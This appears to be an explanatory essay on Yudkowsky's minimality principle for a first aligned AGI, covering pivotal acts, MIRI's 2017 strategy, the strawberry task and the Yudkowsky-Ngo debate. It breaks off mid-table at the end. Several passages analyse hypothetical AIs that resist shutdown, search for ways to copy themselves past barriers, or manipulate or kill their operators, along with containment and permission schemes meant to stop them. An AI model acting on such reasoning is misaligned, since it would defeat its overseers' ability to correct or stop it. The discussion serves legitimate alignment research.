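# The minimality principle: building the first aligned AI with only the cognition a pivotal act needs

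## Pivotal acts and the principle of minimality

The minimality principle is a proposed rule for building the first highly capable artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in 2017. Developers choose one task that would end the danger from later AIs, and they build a system with only the capability and knowledge that task requires. Yudkowsky argues that the first highly capable AI will arrive in very dangerous circumstances, in which a slightly more powerful AI is also slightly more dangerous.

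### The danger, and an act that would end it

These systems are artificial general intelligences, or AGIs. Arbital was an online encyclopedia where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI safety. Its article *Artificial General Intelligence* distinguishes AGIs by how broadly they can learn. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has seen both can imagine a dam made of honeycomb. People can also learn algebra, though evolution never prepared them for it. An AGI would be able to learn just as broadly, including subjects that were new to it when its makers turned it on.

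*A Definition of AGI* instead defines the term by level of ability, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Under either kind of definition, generality comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that humans are far more general than the chess computer Deep Blue but still cannot learn everything. The minimality principle depends on generality being a matter of degree, because otherwise nobody could build an AGI with less of it.

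Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, without harmful side effects. Yudkowsky expects aligning an AGI to be very hard, and he expects other AGIs to follow the first within months. MIRI (2017) used "acute risk period" to mean the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building an unaligned AGI. One developer cannot end this period just by being careful. Even if the first AGI is perfectly safe and only sorts its owners' mail, a less careful group can still build the next one six months later.

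Yudkowsky calls an act that would end the period a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and by late 2021 researchers were using it for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. The minimality principle concerns a narrower kind of pivotal act, in which a single achievement made with a powerful AI prevents later AIs from destroying the world.

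One example is an AI that builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its operators scan fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each can do about 27 years of alignment work in a day. The researchers might still fail, but they would no longer be racing everyone else at the same speed.

Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow on purpose, because almost anyone doing good work can claim that it has some small effect on the far future. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, are not pivotal acts, because neither resolves the alignment problem. Many people seem to have picked up the term from context without reading the definition, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*.

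A more instructive failure is an AI that can only output proofs of theorems chosen in advance, which a machine checks and then discards. This is about as safe as a powerful AI could be, but no one has found an obvious way to save the world by learning that those particular theorems have proofs. A rock would be safer still, so safety alone is easy to achieve. The difficulty, which Arbital treats as the central question about limited AI, is finding an act that is big enough to be pivotal and that an AI could perform without other abilities that would make it much more dangerous to build.

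Some people agree that a large change is needed but reject the idea that one party should bring it about through a single act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that an institution's willingness to carry out such an act is itself harmful, and that this harm might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act from happening. The objection also applies to the minimality principle, because the principle tells a single project how to build an AI for such an act.

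### Least dangerous thinking

In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky first applies the rule to the choice of plan. Among the plans that would stop the next AGIs from destroying the world, he says the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous. He means the plan that "requires the least dangerous cognition from the AGI executing it", though a cautious person would probably take him to mean the one with the fewest risky-looking physical actions. Cognition here is the AI's searching, modelling and planning, as distinct from the actions that follow.

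The two standards can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has an AI persuade the world's governments to sign a treaty, while another has it design microscopic machines. Persuasion on that scale takes detailed models of how particular people think, which the AI could use against its own operators, whereas designing the machines might take only physics and chemistry. By Yudkowsky's standard, the nanotechnology plan could therefore be safer, even though it looks more dangerous. Whether it is safer depends on how much general planning the design work needs, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how to weigh one kind of thought against another.

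He then applies the same principle to the AI's own thinking. If a kind of thought seems dangerous but is sometimes necessary, the AI should use it as rarely as possible. His example is a search for ways to reach a goal with "strategies from across every possible domain".

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the simplest example of why a broad search would be dangerous. If a clever enough AI searches in general for ways to fetch coffee, the search will by default also cover ways to keep people from shutting it down, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Money and computing power also help with fetching coffee, as they do with nearly every other goal. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate aims, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A search confined to battery chemistry doesn't include options such as disabling an off-switch or acquiring money.

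Yudkowsky therefore suggests a design in which most routine operations search within only one domain. The AI would still sometimes need to search across all the domains it knows, but rarely and in view of the programmers. Each such search would require positive permission, and the operators would check the results before the AI continued.

A modest plan alone does not solve this problem, because an AI with a narrow assignment could still run an unrestricted search every time it needed a spare part.

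Developers of a minimal system still need to take other precautions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* partly because readers had taken "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", as if developers could do a little safety work and rely on the system's weakness for the rest. He meant that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities to the minimum, because each further capability they have to align adds difficulty and points of failure. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than anyone intended.

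### A job with an end

An AI can be minimal only if its job is finite, so the principle goes together with a kind of system called a Task AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals.

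A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, because more intelligence and resources always serve an open-ended goal a little better. With a finite task, developers can in principle try to work out how much capability the task needs and build no more than that. But a Task AGI might also try to improve itself unless its developers had solved the problem of preventing it.

A Task AGI can also ask its users what they mean, before and during the work. Its makers have less to specify, because explaining "cure cancer, without killing patients or causing other side effects" is hard but probably easier than explaining everything that people value. Arbital describes the gain as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

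Even a goal with an end is hard to specify. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses an example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Let the broomstick's utility U be 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This looks safe because the goal concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline, and no outcome scores above 1.

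But if the broomstick maximises expected utility, it keeps pouring. The expected value of U is the probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches exactly 1 for a reasoner that allows for faulty cameras or a corrupted memory. If the probability is 0.99 and one more bucket would raise it to 0.991, the broomstick fetches the bucket. A rule that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 lets the broomstick find a good enough plan, carry it out and stop. But flooding the workshop also satisfies this rule, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after one o'clock. Every subprocess inside the AI would also need a similar bound, or a memory-saving routine, for example, might keep trying to save as much memory as it could.

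An AI that does only finite jobs needs somebody to keep assigning new ones, and the proposal's supporters acknowledge as a drawback that this gives that person a great deal of power. The builders of a sovereign face the temptation to abuse their position mainly during development, while the users of a Task AGI face it for as long as they use the system. Yudkowsky's 2016 Arbital article *Moral hazards in AGI development* gives the extreme case of a group of directors who declare themselves God-Emperors.

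Adding overseers does not remove the problem, because they face the same temptation. As a partial remedy, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI carry out a task only if both the programmers and the overseers agree to it, and that neither group be able in practice to proceed alone. The arrangement fails if the technology could be rebuilt within a month to obey only the overseers. He also considers the temptation a reason to want an autonomous AGI eventually, though he would not build one first.

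### What an AI can do, may do and wants

"Limiting" an AI can mean limiting its capabilities, its permissions, or its goals. Capabilities are what the AI is able to do or know, permissions are what its operators let it do with those capabilities, and goals are what it aims at. For example, an AI that has never learned virology cannot design a dangerous virus. An AI that knows virology but has no access to a laboratory's systems is not permitted to make the virus, though it could still design it. An AI with both the knowledge and the access might not aim to do either, but safety then depends entirely on its goals being what the developers believe they are.

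Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* makes a related distinction, using Internet access as the example. A directed AI with full access does good with it, because it aims at good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI that suddenly receives an Internet feed does nothing with it, because its programmers have not approved the Internet as something for it to think about. Opposing an AI means cutting its computers off from the network and putting the processors in a metal cage that blocks radio waves, in case it finds a way to use its memory as a transmitter.

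The two divisions do not match exactly. Directing is about what the AI wants, and opposing is mostly about what it may do. However, the limited AI in the Internet example might be clever enough to use the network but never searches for ways to do so. The minimality principle favours limits of this kind. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, someone asked about running an imperfect system at a small enough scale that its remaining flaw would not show. The answer in *Two clarifications* was that developers who have to rely heavily on this are probably in a really bad state. It described systems that never search for unwanted solutions as promising, but not systems that search for them and fail because their makers gave them too little hardware.

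The reason for this preference is that developers who rely on an AI failing to find a way out are betting that they thought of every route, when the AI may be better at searching than they are. Arbital compares barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't intend the core to melt.

### Whether a limit holds, and who builds first

Developers who deliberately leave something out of an AI have to show that the limit holds. Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives a general reason to doubt that it will. An AGI uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a handmade module for each, so its developers cannot simply build the two abilities at different strengths. General machinery can also bring back forbidden subjects. If developers try to build an AI that never thinks about its off-switch, a general search for good explanations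 will still tend to find the off-switch, because the best explanation of the world around the AI includes one.

Even if its limits hold, a limited AI is useful for a pivotal act only if someone can build it before a rival builds an unlimited one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in the comments on Arbital's entry on Task AGI. He argued that a system that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision soon becomes impractical and is at an enormous disadvantage against one that predicts what the person would have said. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people so completely is itself one of the hard problems, and that a conservative AI that keeps side effects small and lets people check the large ones is plausibly much easier to build safely. His answer addresses safety better than speed, and the leading developers are competing on speed. *AI 2040*, a set of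 forecasts and recommendations published by the AI Futures Project in 2026 and written by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes AI companies as racing to build systems "smarter than humans in every way".

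## MIRI's 2017 case for a minimal aligned AGI

The strategy MIRI published in December 2017 requires, among other things, a lead over rival developers. MIRI's staff developed it by working backwards from the outcome they wanted. They asked what the most likely way of reaching that outcome was, then asked the same about each answer until they came to something people could already do.

### From a good future back to research

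This produced a chain of eight steps, starting with the event furthest in the future. Each step depends on the next one in the list:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be, and brings it about.
2. People first have a stable period in which to learn enough to make that decision well.
3. Somebody ends the acute risk period, so that the stable period can begin.
4. They end it with some risk-reducing technology.
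5. AGIs that carry out limited tasks help to develop this technology.
6. Developers build a "minimal aligned AGI" to do those tasks.
7. The developers have (a) a technological lead and a well-run project, and (b) a good understanding of what each part of their system computes.
8. Leading researchers have already steered towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

In the first three steps, MIRI explains why a minimal system might be enough. It thought that people who had to settle the long-run future in a hurry would make catastrophic mistakes, so it wanted to deal with the emergency first and the long-run future later. The AGI in step 6 therefore only needs to do "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks", which doesn't require knowing what a good future looks like.

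Step 5 depends on a forecast that AGI will arrive before any other technology that could serve the same purpose. MIRI called the whole chain its "mainline" success scenario, and thought some less likely paths also deserved effort.

At least two readers took the list for MIRI's own plan, a mistake that Bensinger corrects in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. The list described what MIRI's staff would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. MIRI was not trying to build an AGI. Nor does the list imply that the approach would probably work, since a minimal aligned AGI could feature in most of the good futures even if nearly every attempt to build one fails.

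For step 7a, MIRI wanted a project with strong secrecy, trustworthy leadership, enough resources, a commitment to the common good and a heavy emphasis on alignment. Trustworthy leadership meant, among other things, that non-technical managers would not object if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. MIRI did not believe any project in 2017 met all of these conditions.

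For 7b, developers should be able to explain which problem each part of all the serious thinking in their system is solving, and why the parts are safe together. MIRI compared this to secure software, which engineers build so that an expert can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses. Developers would also have to reject any change that made the system harder to explain, presumably even if it made the system work better.

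The minimality principle depends heavily on 7b. A small system leaves its developers less to explain, but to know that it is small, they need to understand what it computes well enough to tell what it lacks. This is difficult with modern AI because companies train their models on huge amounts of data instead of designing them part by part. MIRI (2025) describes such models as "grown, not crafted."

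Step 8 affects how long a lead the project needs. MIRI expected that, for most kinds of AGI, developers who left alignment until after building the system would face delays of several years. A project with an unsuitable design would then need to be years ahead of everyone else, but a more suitable design would shorten the lead it needs.

### Points of failure

MIRI's claim that each extra capability adds difficulty and points of failure comes with very little explanation.

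The argument behind it seems to be that the more capabilities a system has, the less likely its developers are to align all of them. They need an account of why each capability is safe, and any of these accounts could be wrong. In a sufficiently powerful system, one mistake could be fatal.

Suppose that each capability carries an independent 5% chance of a fatal alignment error. The chance of avoiding every error with n capabilities is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten capabilities and 81% for four. Developers who can carry out the pivotal act with four capabilities instead of ten therefore cut the chance of disaster from about 40% to 19%. These numbers are only illustrative, and neither MIRI nor Bensinger gives any, but they make it easier to see how much the reduction in risk depends on the assumptions.

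| Assumption | Success with ten capabilities | Success with four |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 5% for each capability | 60% | 81% |
| One shared flaw with a 5% chance, and no other errors | 95% | 95% |
| A shared flaw with a 30% chance, plus independent errors at 5% | 42% | 57% |
| Errors only between pairs of capabilities, 1% for each pair | 64% | 94% |
| Careful work: independent errors at 2% | 82% | 92% |
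| Careless work: independent errors at 20% | 11% | 41% |

The toy model's most doubtful assumption is independence. An AI with the wrong goal will use all its capabilities to pursue it. With a 30% chance of such a flaw, leaving out six capabilities still helps, but leaving out more can't raise the chance of success above 70%. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the organisation's current position, puts wrong goals at the centre of its case for extinction risk. Minimality does little to make a wrong goal less likely. It might reduce the harm, since an AI with fewer capabilities can do less damage, but the toy model leaves this out because it counts every error as fatal.

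Some errors might come from the way capabilities combine. An AI that knows chemistry and an AI that can order supplies may each be safe, while an AI that can do both is not. If so, the argument for a small system is much stronger, because ten capabilities form 45 pairs and four form only 6.

Some knowledge also reduces risk. An AI that designs a chemical plant without knowing any toxicology can't foresee that a by-product will poison the river. Suppose its developers add toxicology to a system with four capabilities. The addition has its own 5% chance of a fatal error, but it lowers the chance for each of the other four from 5% to 3%, so the overall chance of success rises from 81% to 84%. Adding toxicology lowers the overall risk as long as it brings the other four below about 3.8% each. The smallest system that can do a task is therefore not always the safest, and developers would have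 to weigh the risk each piece of knowledge adds against the risk it removes.

They would also have to decide what counts as one capability, since chemistry could be counted as one or as a hundred. Because an AGI uses much of the same machinery for different subjects, removing a subject from the list might remove very little of the machinery or the risk.

A commenter under *Two clarifications* doubted that a minimal AGI could exist, using arithmetic as an analogy. A builder either understands arithmetic and can make a perfect calculator, or doesn't and will make a hopeless one, so it is hard to picture a "minimal" calculator in between. If intelligence also comes from one simple algorithm, the first AGI might be fully capable from the start. MIRI now expects weak AIs to have an odd mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, which is more consistent with abilities arriving separately. But it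 also points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human. Even if an intermediate level exists, developers could pass it before they notice.

### Minimal, not minimally aligned

The toy model shows why Bensinger insisted that a minimal system still needs thorough safety work. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% through careful work helps a ten-capability system about as much as removing six capabilities does, and doing both gives a 92% chance of success. If the developers instead become careless because the system is small, and the error rate rises to 20%, the small system succeeds only 41% of the time, less often than the larger system built with ordinary care.

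An example shows why an AI that never searches for unwanted solutions is preferable to one that searches and fails.

Suppose one AI never looks for a way to copy itself to an outside server, while another looks constantly and fails because it has too little memory. They may seem equally safe from the outside, since neither has ever copied itself out. But if somebody doubles the memory, the second AI may succeed, while the first has no more reason to try. The second AI also gets many chances. If a barrier stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give the AI about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

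The second AI's search is also a sign that its developers have already made a mistake. They didn't want the system to look for a way out, so they must be wrong about what some of its parts are doing, and they don't know what else they have missed. Adding memory limits or locks doesn't correct that mistake.

It is harder, though, to confirm that a search never happens than to test a barrier, and developers would need the kind of understanding described in step 7b to do it. Barriers also have the advantage that a failed attempt to get past one can alert the operators. Developers could reasonably want both an AI designed not to search and barriers that show them if it does.

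### Objections to the pivotal act

The researcher Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. He considers a laboratory that intends to use its AGI to destroy everyone else's AI chips. Other laboratories would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, so they would hurry to build an AGI first and carry out a pivotal act of their own. The original laboratory would also have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might then wonder whether one of them would slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on the company in the name of some greater good.

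A minimal design does little to answer this. Rivals would react to what the laboratory planned to do, and knowing that the AI had used only chemistry to work out how wouldn't reassure them much. The secrecy MIRI wanted in 7a could make things worse, because outsiders couldn't check that the system was as limited as its owners claimed.

Critch would prefer a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure Internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would separately design and build the devices and install them in different places. He thinks this is safer and more practical than a single act, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

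In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asks who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He says he had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI) as his example to be frank about how frightening such a step would be. He thinks Critch's proposal sounds milder mainly because it is vaguer.

I.e., the two are partly arguing about different things.

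Yudkowsky asks how much force it takes to stop every dangerous AI project, and the answer may be the same whoever does it. Critch is concerned with the years beforehand, when laboratories know one another's intentions, and he could be right that a shared effort frightens rivals less even if it ends in just as much coercion. He also accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal, and takes this as a reason for no single actor to attempt a pivotal act.

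Another objection is that the first AGI should be minimal but need not perform a pivotal act. On this view, developers should make it as safe as they can, even if it does nothing to end the acute risk period, because they would learn from it how to align a stronger one. A pivotal act would require a more powerful system, which might not stop when the act is over. Even if it did stop, the act would anger many people. The developers would be tempted to use the AI again to protect themselves, and could end up ruling by force.

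The reply comes from step 3 of MIRI's chain. Lessons from a safe first system are useful only if there is time to apply them, and a less careful group might build an unsafe AGI within months. This is a good reply if nothing else is holding the other groups back. If governments were holding them back, developers could start with the safest system they could think of and take their time building the next one.

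### MIRI's change of course

MIRI planned to contribute to step 8, the search for kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme and planned to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

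Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, quoted that verdict in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) and announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Until shortly before then, MIRI had put much more hope in a solution using aligned AI than in an international agreement. It had since become less hopeful about technical work, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In late 2023, the MIRI researchers who answered a poll gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

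Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other known plan was even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the goal as an agreement between governments to hold back the most advanced AI "for a very long time".

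This change leaves the first three steps of the 2017 chain in place. MIRI still wants to end the acute risk period, but it now wants governments to end it by halting development, without first building an AGI to help. The points-of-failure argument is no weaker than it was, but MIRI lost hope that anyone would understand an AGI well enough, and soon enough, to build a minimal one safely.

On MIRI's present view, a system is also unlikely to stay minimal. *The Problem* predicts that AI with human-level generality will probably soon lead to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

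By the end of 2025 MIRI worked mainly on communications and governance, with a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its governance team compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI and found that only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI has drafted a treaty for such a halt and wants the US government to lead the effort. According to *rcc's Shortform* (2026), MIRI launched a public campaign about extinction risk in November 2026, including a video it intends to show in cinemas.

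A footnote to the 2024 update records one dissenting view within MIRI about the new priorities, that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that more of it should support regulation. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, think that people at their present level of intelligence should not try to align an AGI, and should first find ways to make humans smarter, for example by running human minds as software. In the pivotal act that scans fifty researchers' brains, an AGI builds the scanner. Soares and Yudkowsky would now have people build it, and leave alignment to the smarter minds that result.

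## How much cognition a pivotal act would need: the strawberry task

To build no more AI than a pivotal act requires, developers need some idea of how much that is. Yudkowsky has an act in mind but won't name it in public. He argues instead from two stand-ins: copying a strawberry and disabling the world's AI chips.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, first used strawberries to illustrate the problem of describing a goal to an AGI. He asked how to tell it that "give me a strawberry" rules out a plastic one. He set aside side effects and whether the AI might mug somebody for the strawberry.

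The harder version comes from a podcast interview, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). The AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate without destroying the world. In later versions, it must then stop. Nobody knows how to make two such strawberries, so the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology. But the task is clearly physically possible, and it raises no deep moral question.

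Yudkowsky told Harris that this task contains at least 90% of the work of alignment. A very capable AI might build other superintelligences to help it, stop people from switching it off, or surround the plate with fortresses. Each of these would make success slightly more likely, just as each extra bucket does when filling the cauldron.

He also doubted that anyone could give an AI this goal. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to pass on their genes. Training an AI very hard to copy strawberries could likewise produce goals that have little to do with strawberries.

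In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares treats the task as a test of three things. An AI that can copy cells is capable. If it makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers know how to direct it. If it then does nothing more, it is probably corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down.

Some alignment researchers think the task is misleading. Plenty of people love dogs, but nobody cares about one pair of strawberries and nothing else, so an AGI that fills the future with dogs may be easier to build than one that makes two strawberries and stops. An AI with good values might even fail the test, because about 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about them wouldn't stop acting once the strawberries were on the plate. The strawberry task could then be harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act, which would make it a poor measure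 of the minimum a pivotal act needs.

Defenders of the strawberry task say it is about as difficult as the pivotal acts they find most promising. One critic would prefer to have a robot make coffee in an unfamiliar home, but a person could steer that robot by remote control, so its success would be little evidence that people can direct an AI that does what they can't.

It is also unclear how clever the AI would have to be. One commenter guessed that a thousand people could do the job in a hundred years without great insight. They would grow the fruit away from the plant, simplify its genome and learn to correct the growth of individual cells, finding out millions of small facts by experiment. An AI could do the same 100,000 person-years of work in steps that people could check.

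But a project with rivals doesn't have a hundred years. To finish in one year, it would have to run an enormous number of experiments at once or correctly predict most of their results without running them. Predicting that many results would take a powerful mind. Another commenter doubted that the slow method would work at all, because tiny differences between cells grow as the cells divide. The fruit might need controllers inside it, and somebody would have to invent them.

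### Disabling the chips

The second stand-in is closer to a real pivotal act. An AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy only the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend this. The machines would have to work everywhere on Earth, among countless complications, which makes the act needlessly hard to align. He uses it as an example because every act he considers sufficient is politically unacceptable, and if this one outrages listeners, he can tell them he isn't planning it.

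He calls the chip example a mild overestimate of the power required. The AI could copy its strawberries in a closed room without changing the rest of the world, so that task tests whether developers can direct an AI that can invent new technology. The chip task tests whether that AI is also powerful enough for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky also tests other people's proposals for safe AI by asking whether the AI could shut down all the chips in the world. If it couldn't, he considers it too weak for a pivotal act, and if it could, he doubts that the proposal has made it easy to align.

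### No weak act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky generalized this, writing that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. If a weak AI could perform a pivotal act, people could probably do it already, and they haven't. The rivals they would need to stop are about as able as they are. The AI therefore has to work out something that its makers couldn't.

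His standard for safety here is very low. He would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal act if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50%.

The argument shows that the AI must add something people lack, but that could be a greater quantity of work rather than deeper insight. No laboratory can pay for 100,000 person-years of competent routine work, and many modest AIs might do it using only steps a graduate student could follow. Yudkowsky would ask which pivotal act consists of such work. He says people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one, which is some evidence that none exists, though not proof.

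*AGI Ruin* also claims that a pivotal AI must operate at a level of capability where it could kill everyone. An AI that is able and authorised to build nanotechnology already has the means. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as engineers actively maintain certain properties. Developers can correct mistakes while the system is weak, but once it is dangerous, a single serious mistake could kill everyone before they can correct it.

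The developers can't train the system on the real task either. AI training usually involves a huge number of failures, and a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost far too much. The system has to learn on cheaper and safer problems, and both its skills and its good behaviour then have to carry over to the real one. A minimal design might make this easier, but the developers would still be operating a system capable of killing people.

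### Red cars and blue cars

The claim in *AGI Ruin* that most threatens the minimality principle is Yudkowsky's view that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved will also solve problems they would rather leave alone. His example is an AI trained to drive using only red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, because colour makes almost no difference to driving. Its developers could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't teach it to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones.

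If he is right, developers can't choose an AI's capabilities one at a time. An AI that is excellent at designing machines might already have most of what it needs to manipulate its operators, even if it has never tried.

Humans are Yudkowsky's main evidence. Evolution selected for skill at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics, which had never been selected for. He thinks the language model GPT-3 supports him too, because it learned many skills without separate training in each.

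But a system can have some abilities without others. Ngo, whose debate with Yudkowsky is described below, pointed out that people who don't know how two abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect anything that sees to hear as well. Developers can't use the car comparison to work out whether chemistry and persuasion are more like red and blue cars or more like sight and hearing. Facts may be easier to leave out than skills, and researchers have tested this by removing a subject from a model's training data.

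Even if Yudkowsky is right about skills, a weaker form of the principle still holds, because an AI can be able to think about something without ever doing so. In 2021 he guessed that the first workable alignment method would be "98%" a matter of not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't need. On this view, developers limit what the AI thinks about because they can't limit what it is capable of. The AI still has the unwanted skill, so a single lapse could lead the AI to use it.

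Yudkowsky noted that if an AI did generalise less than people, it might also be worse at carrying its good behaviour over from safe training to dangerous work.

### Ngo's alternatives

According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, Yudkowsky debated these questions in writing with Richard Ngo, a researcher on OpenAI's Futures team, in September 2021. Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult, but he hoped that somewhat weaker AIs could do most of the work first, so people wouldn't have to do it alone.

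His proposed pivotal act was a breakthrough in alignment research. He expected AIs to become superhuman at understanding the world before they became superhuman at seeking power. Humans evolved among rivals in a harsh environment, which rewarded seeking power, while training an AI on mathematics or science rewards seeking power much less.

Yudkowsky replied that alignment research was a worse choice than nanotechnology. An AI doing alignment research would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering.

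They tried mathematics as a simpler case. Yudkowsky conceded that he would tell everyone to work on a machine-checked proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach if that proof would save the world. An AI might find it by combining a vast memory for shallow patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as people do. But he objected that no such proof would save the world.

He thought science was harder to contain. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to tell them apart, and people have to judge the results. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be meaningfully safer. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that used only this ability.

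Ngo then suggested ways to weaken a more general AI, such as training it on experiments lasting a few hours or days so that it would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky considered a short memory an obvious precaution but didn't trust it. He recalled a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (pieces of text) that turned out to work on stretches of about 4,000. Traces of earlier events could also remain in whatever the AI was still allowed to see.

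Ngo also suggested an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the search for plans that work. He imagined a machine with no mind that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. Its outputs would include killing anyone likely to interfere, because that would lead to more paperclips. A planner that finds equally effective plans is dangerous for the same reason, even if people carry them out. He conceded that Ngo's planner might be a little safer, but if somebody gave it the actual world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the kind of system Ngo wanted to avoid.

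Soares, who moderated, compared a good plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. In this comparison, an operator who shuts the AI down is like fog, and one who changes its goal is like a mirror. Developers need a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them, but being good at overcoming obstacles doesn't by itself make an AI treat its operators differently.

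Ngo asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% would be lethal in a system that designs nanotechnology. He thought the share would have to be so small that the AI never completed a thought about how to kill its operators.

*Practically-A-Book Review* describes Yudkowsky as seeing the same pattern in such proposals as in perpetual-motion machines, whose inventors answer each objection by adding more pulleys. The comparison is unfair to Ngo in one respect, because physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas Yudkowsky said that his understanding of intelligence rules out very little. He was predicting what developers would find first, using methods like today's and with rivals close behind.

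Perhaps Ngo's best question was how much modelling people would help an AI that designs nanotechnology, compared with simply getting better at nanotechnology. If it would help very little, training might never push the AI to do it. Yudkowsky replied that humans developed nuclear power even though it hadn't helped their ancestors. Ngo answered that humans are a special case because their genes can't hold much knowledge. Each generation has to relearn almost everything, which favours general learning, whereas a neural network can keep what it has learned.

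Ngo's point is strongest for a system trained only on physics and chemistry. It is much weaker for a language model, because training it to predict human text directly rewards modelling people.

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that AIs could beat humans at many tasks without being able to take over the world. He called a narrow nanotechnology engineer that never learned enough to notice the people around it one of the more plausible miracles. But he thought a pivotal act needed an AI noticeably better than any human at engineering, and that an AI that capable would have lost most of the gaps and inconsistencies Ngo was relying on. Ngo thought an AI only slightly above human level might be enough, and that it could still have those gaps.

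Ngo suggested that AI could help monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together, or could produce evidence of danger that persuaded leaders to slow down. Yudkowsky thought countries wouldn't accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that persuasion on this scale was superhuman manipulation. They then set geopolitics aside, although it greatly affects how much cognition a pivotal act would need from an AI. If governments would respond to ordinary evidence, the act might need very little.

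### Which act needs the least dangerous thinking

Yudkowsky ranks engineering as less dangerous than modelling people or writing AI code. Someone with different fears would rank the candidates differently. The ratings below are this report's rough judgements, and neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo gives any ratings.

| Candidate act | Models of people | Power over matter | Knowledge of how to build minds | Planning around opponents |
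|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering materials and machines that disable AI chips | Low | High | Low | High |
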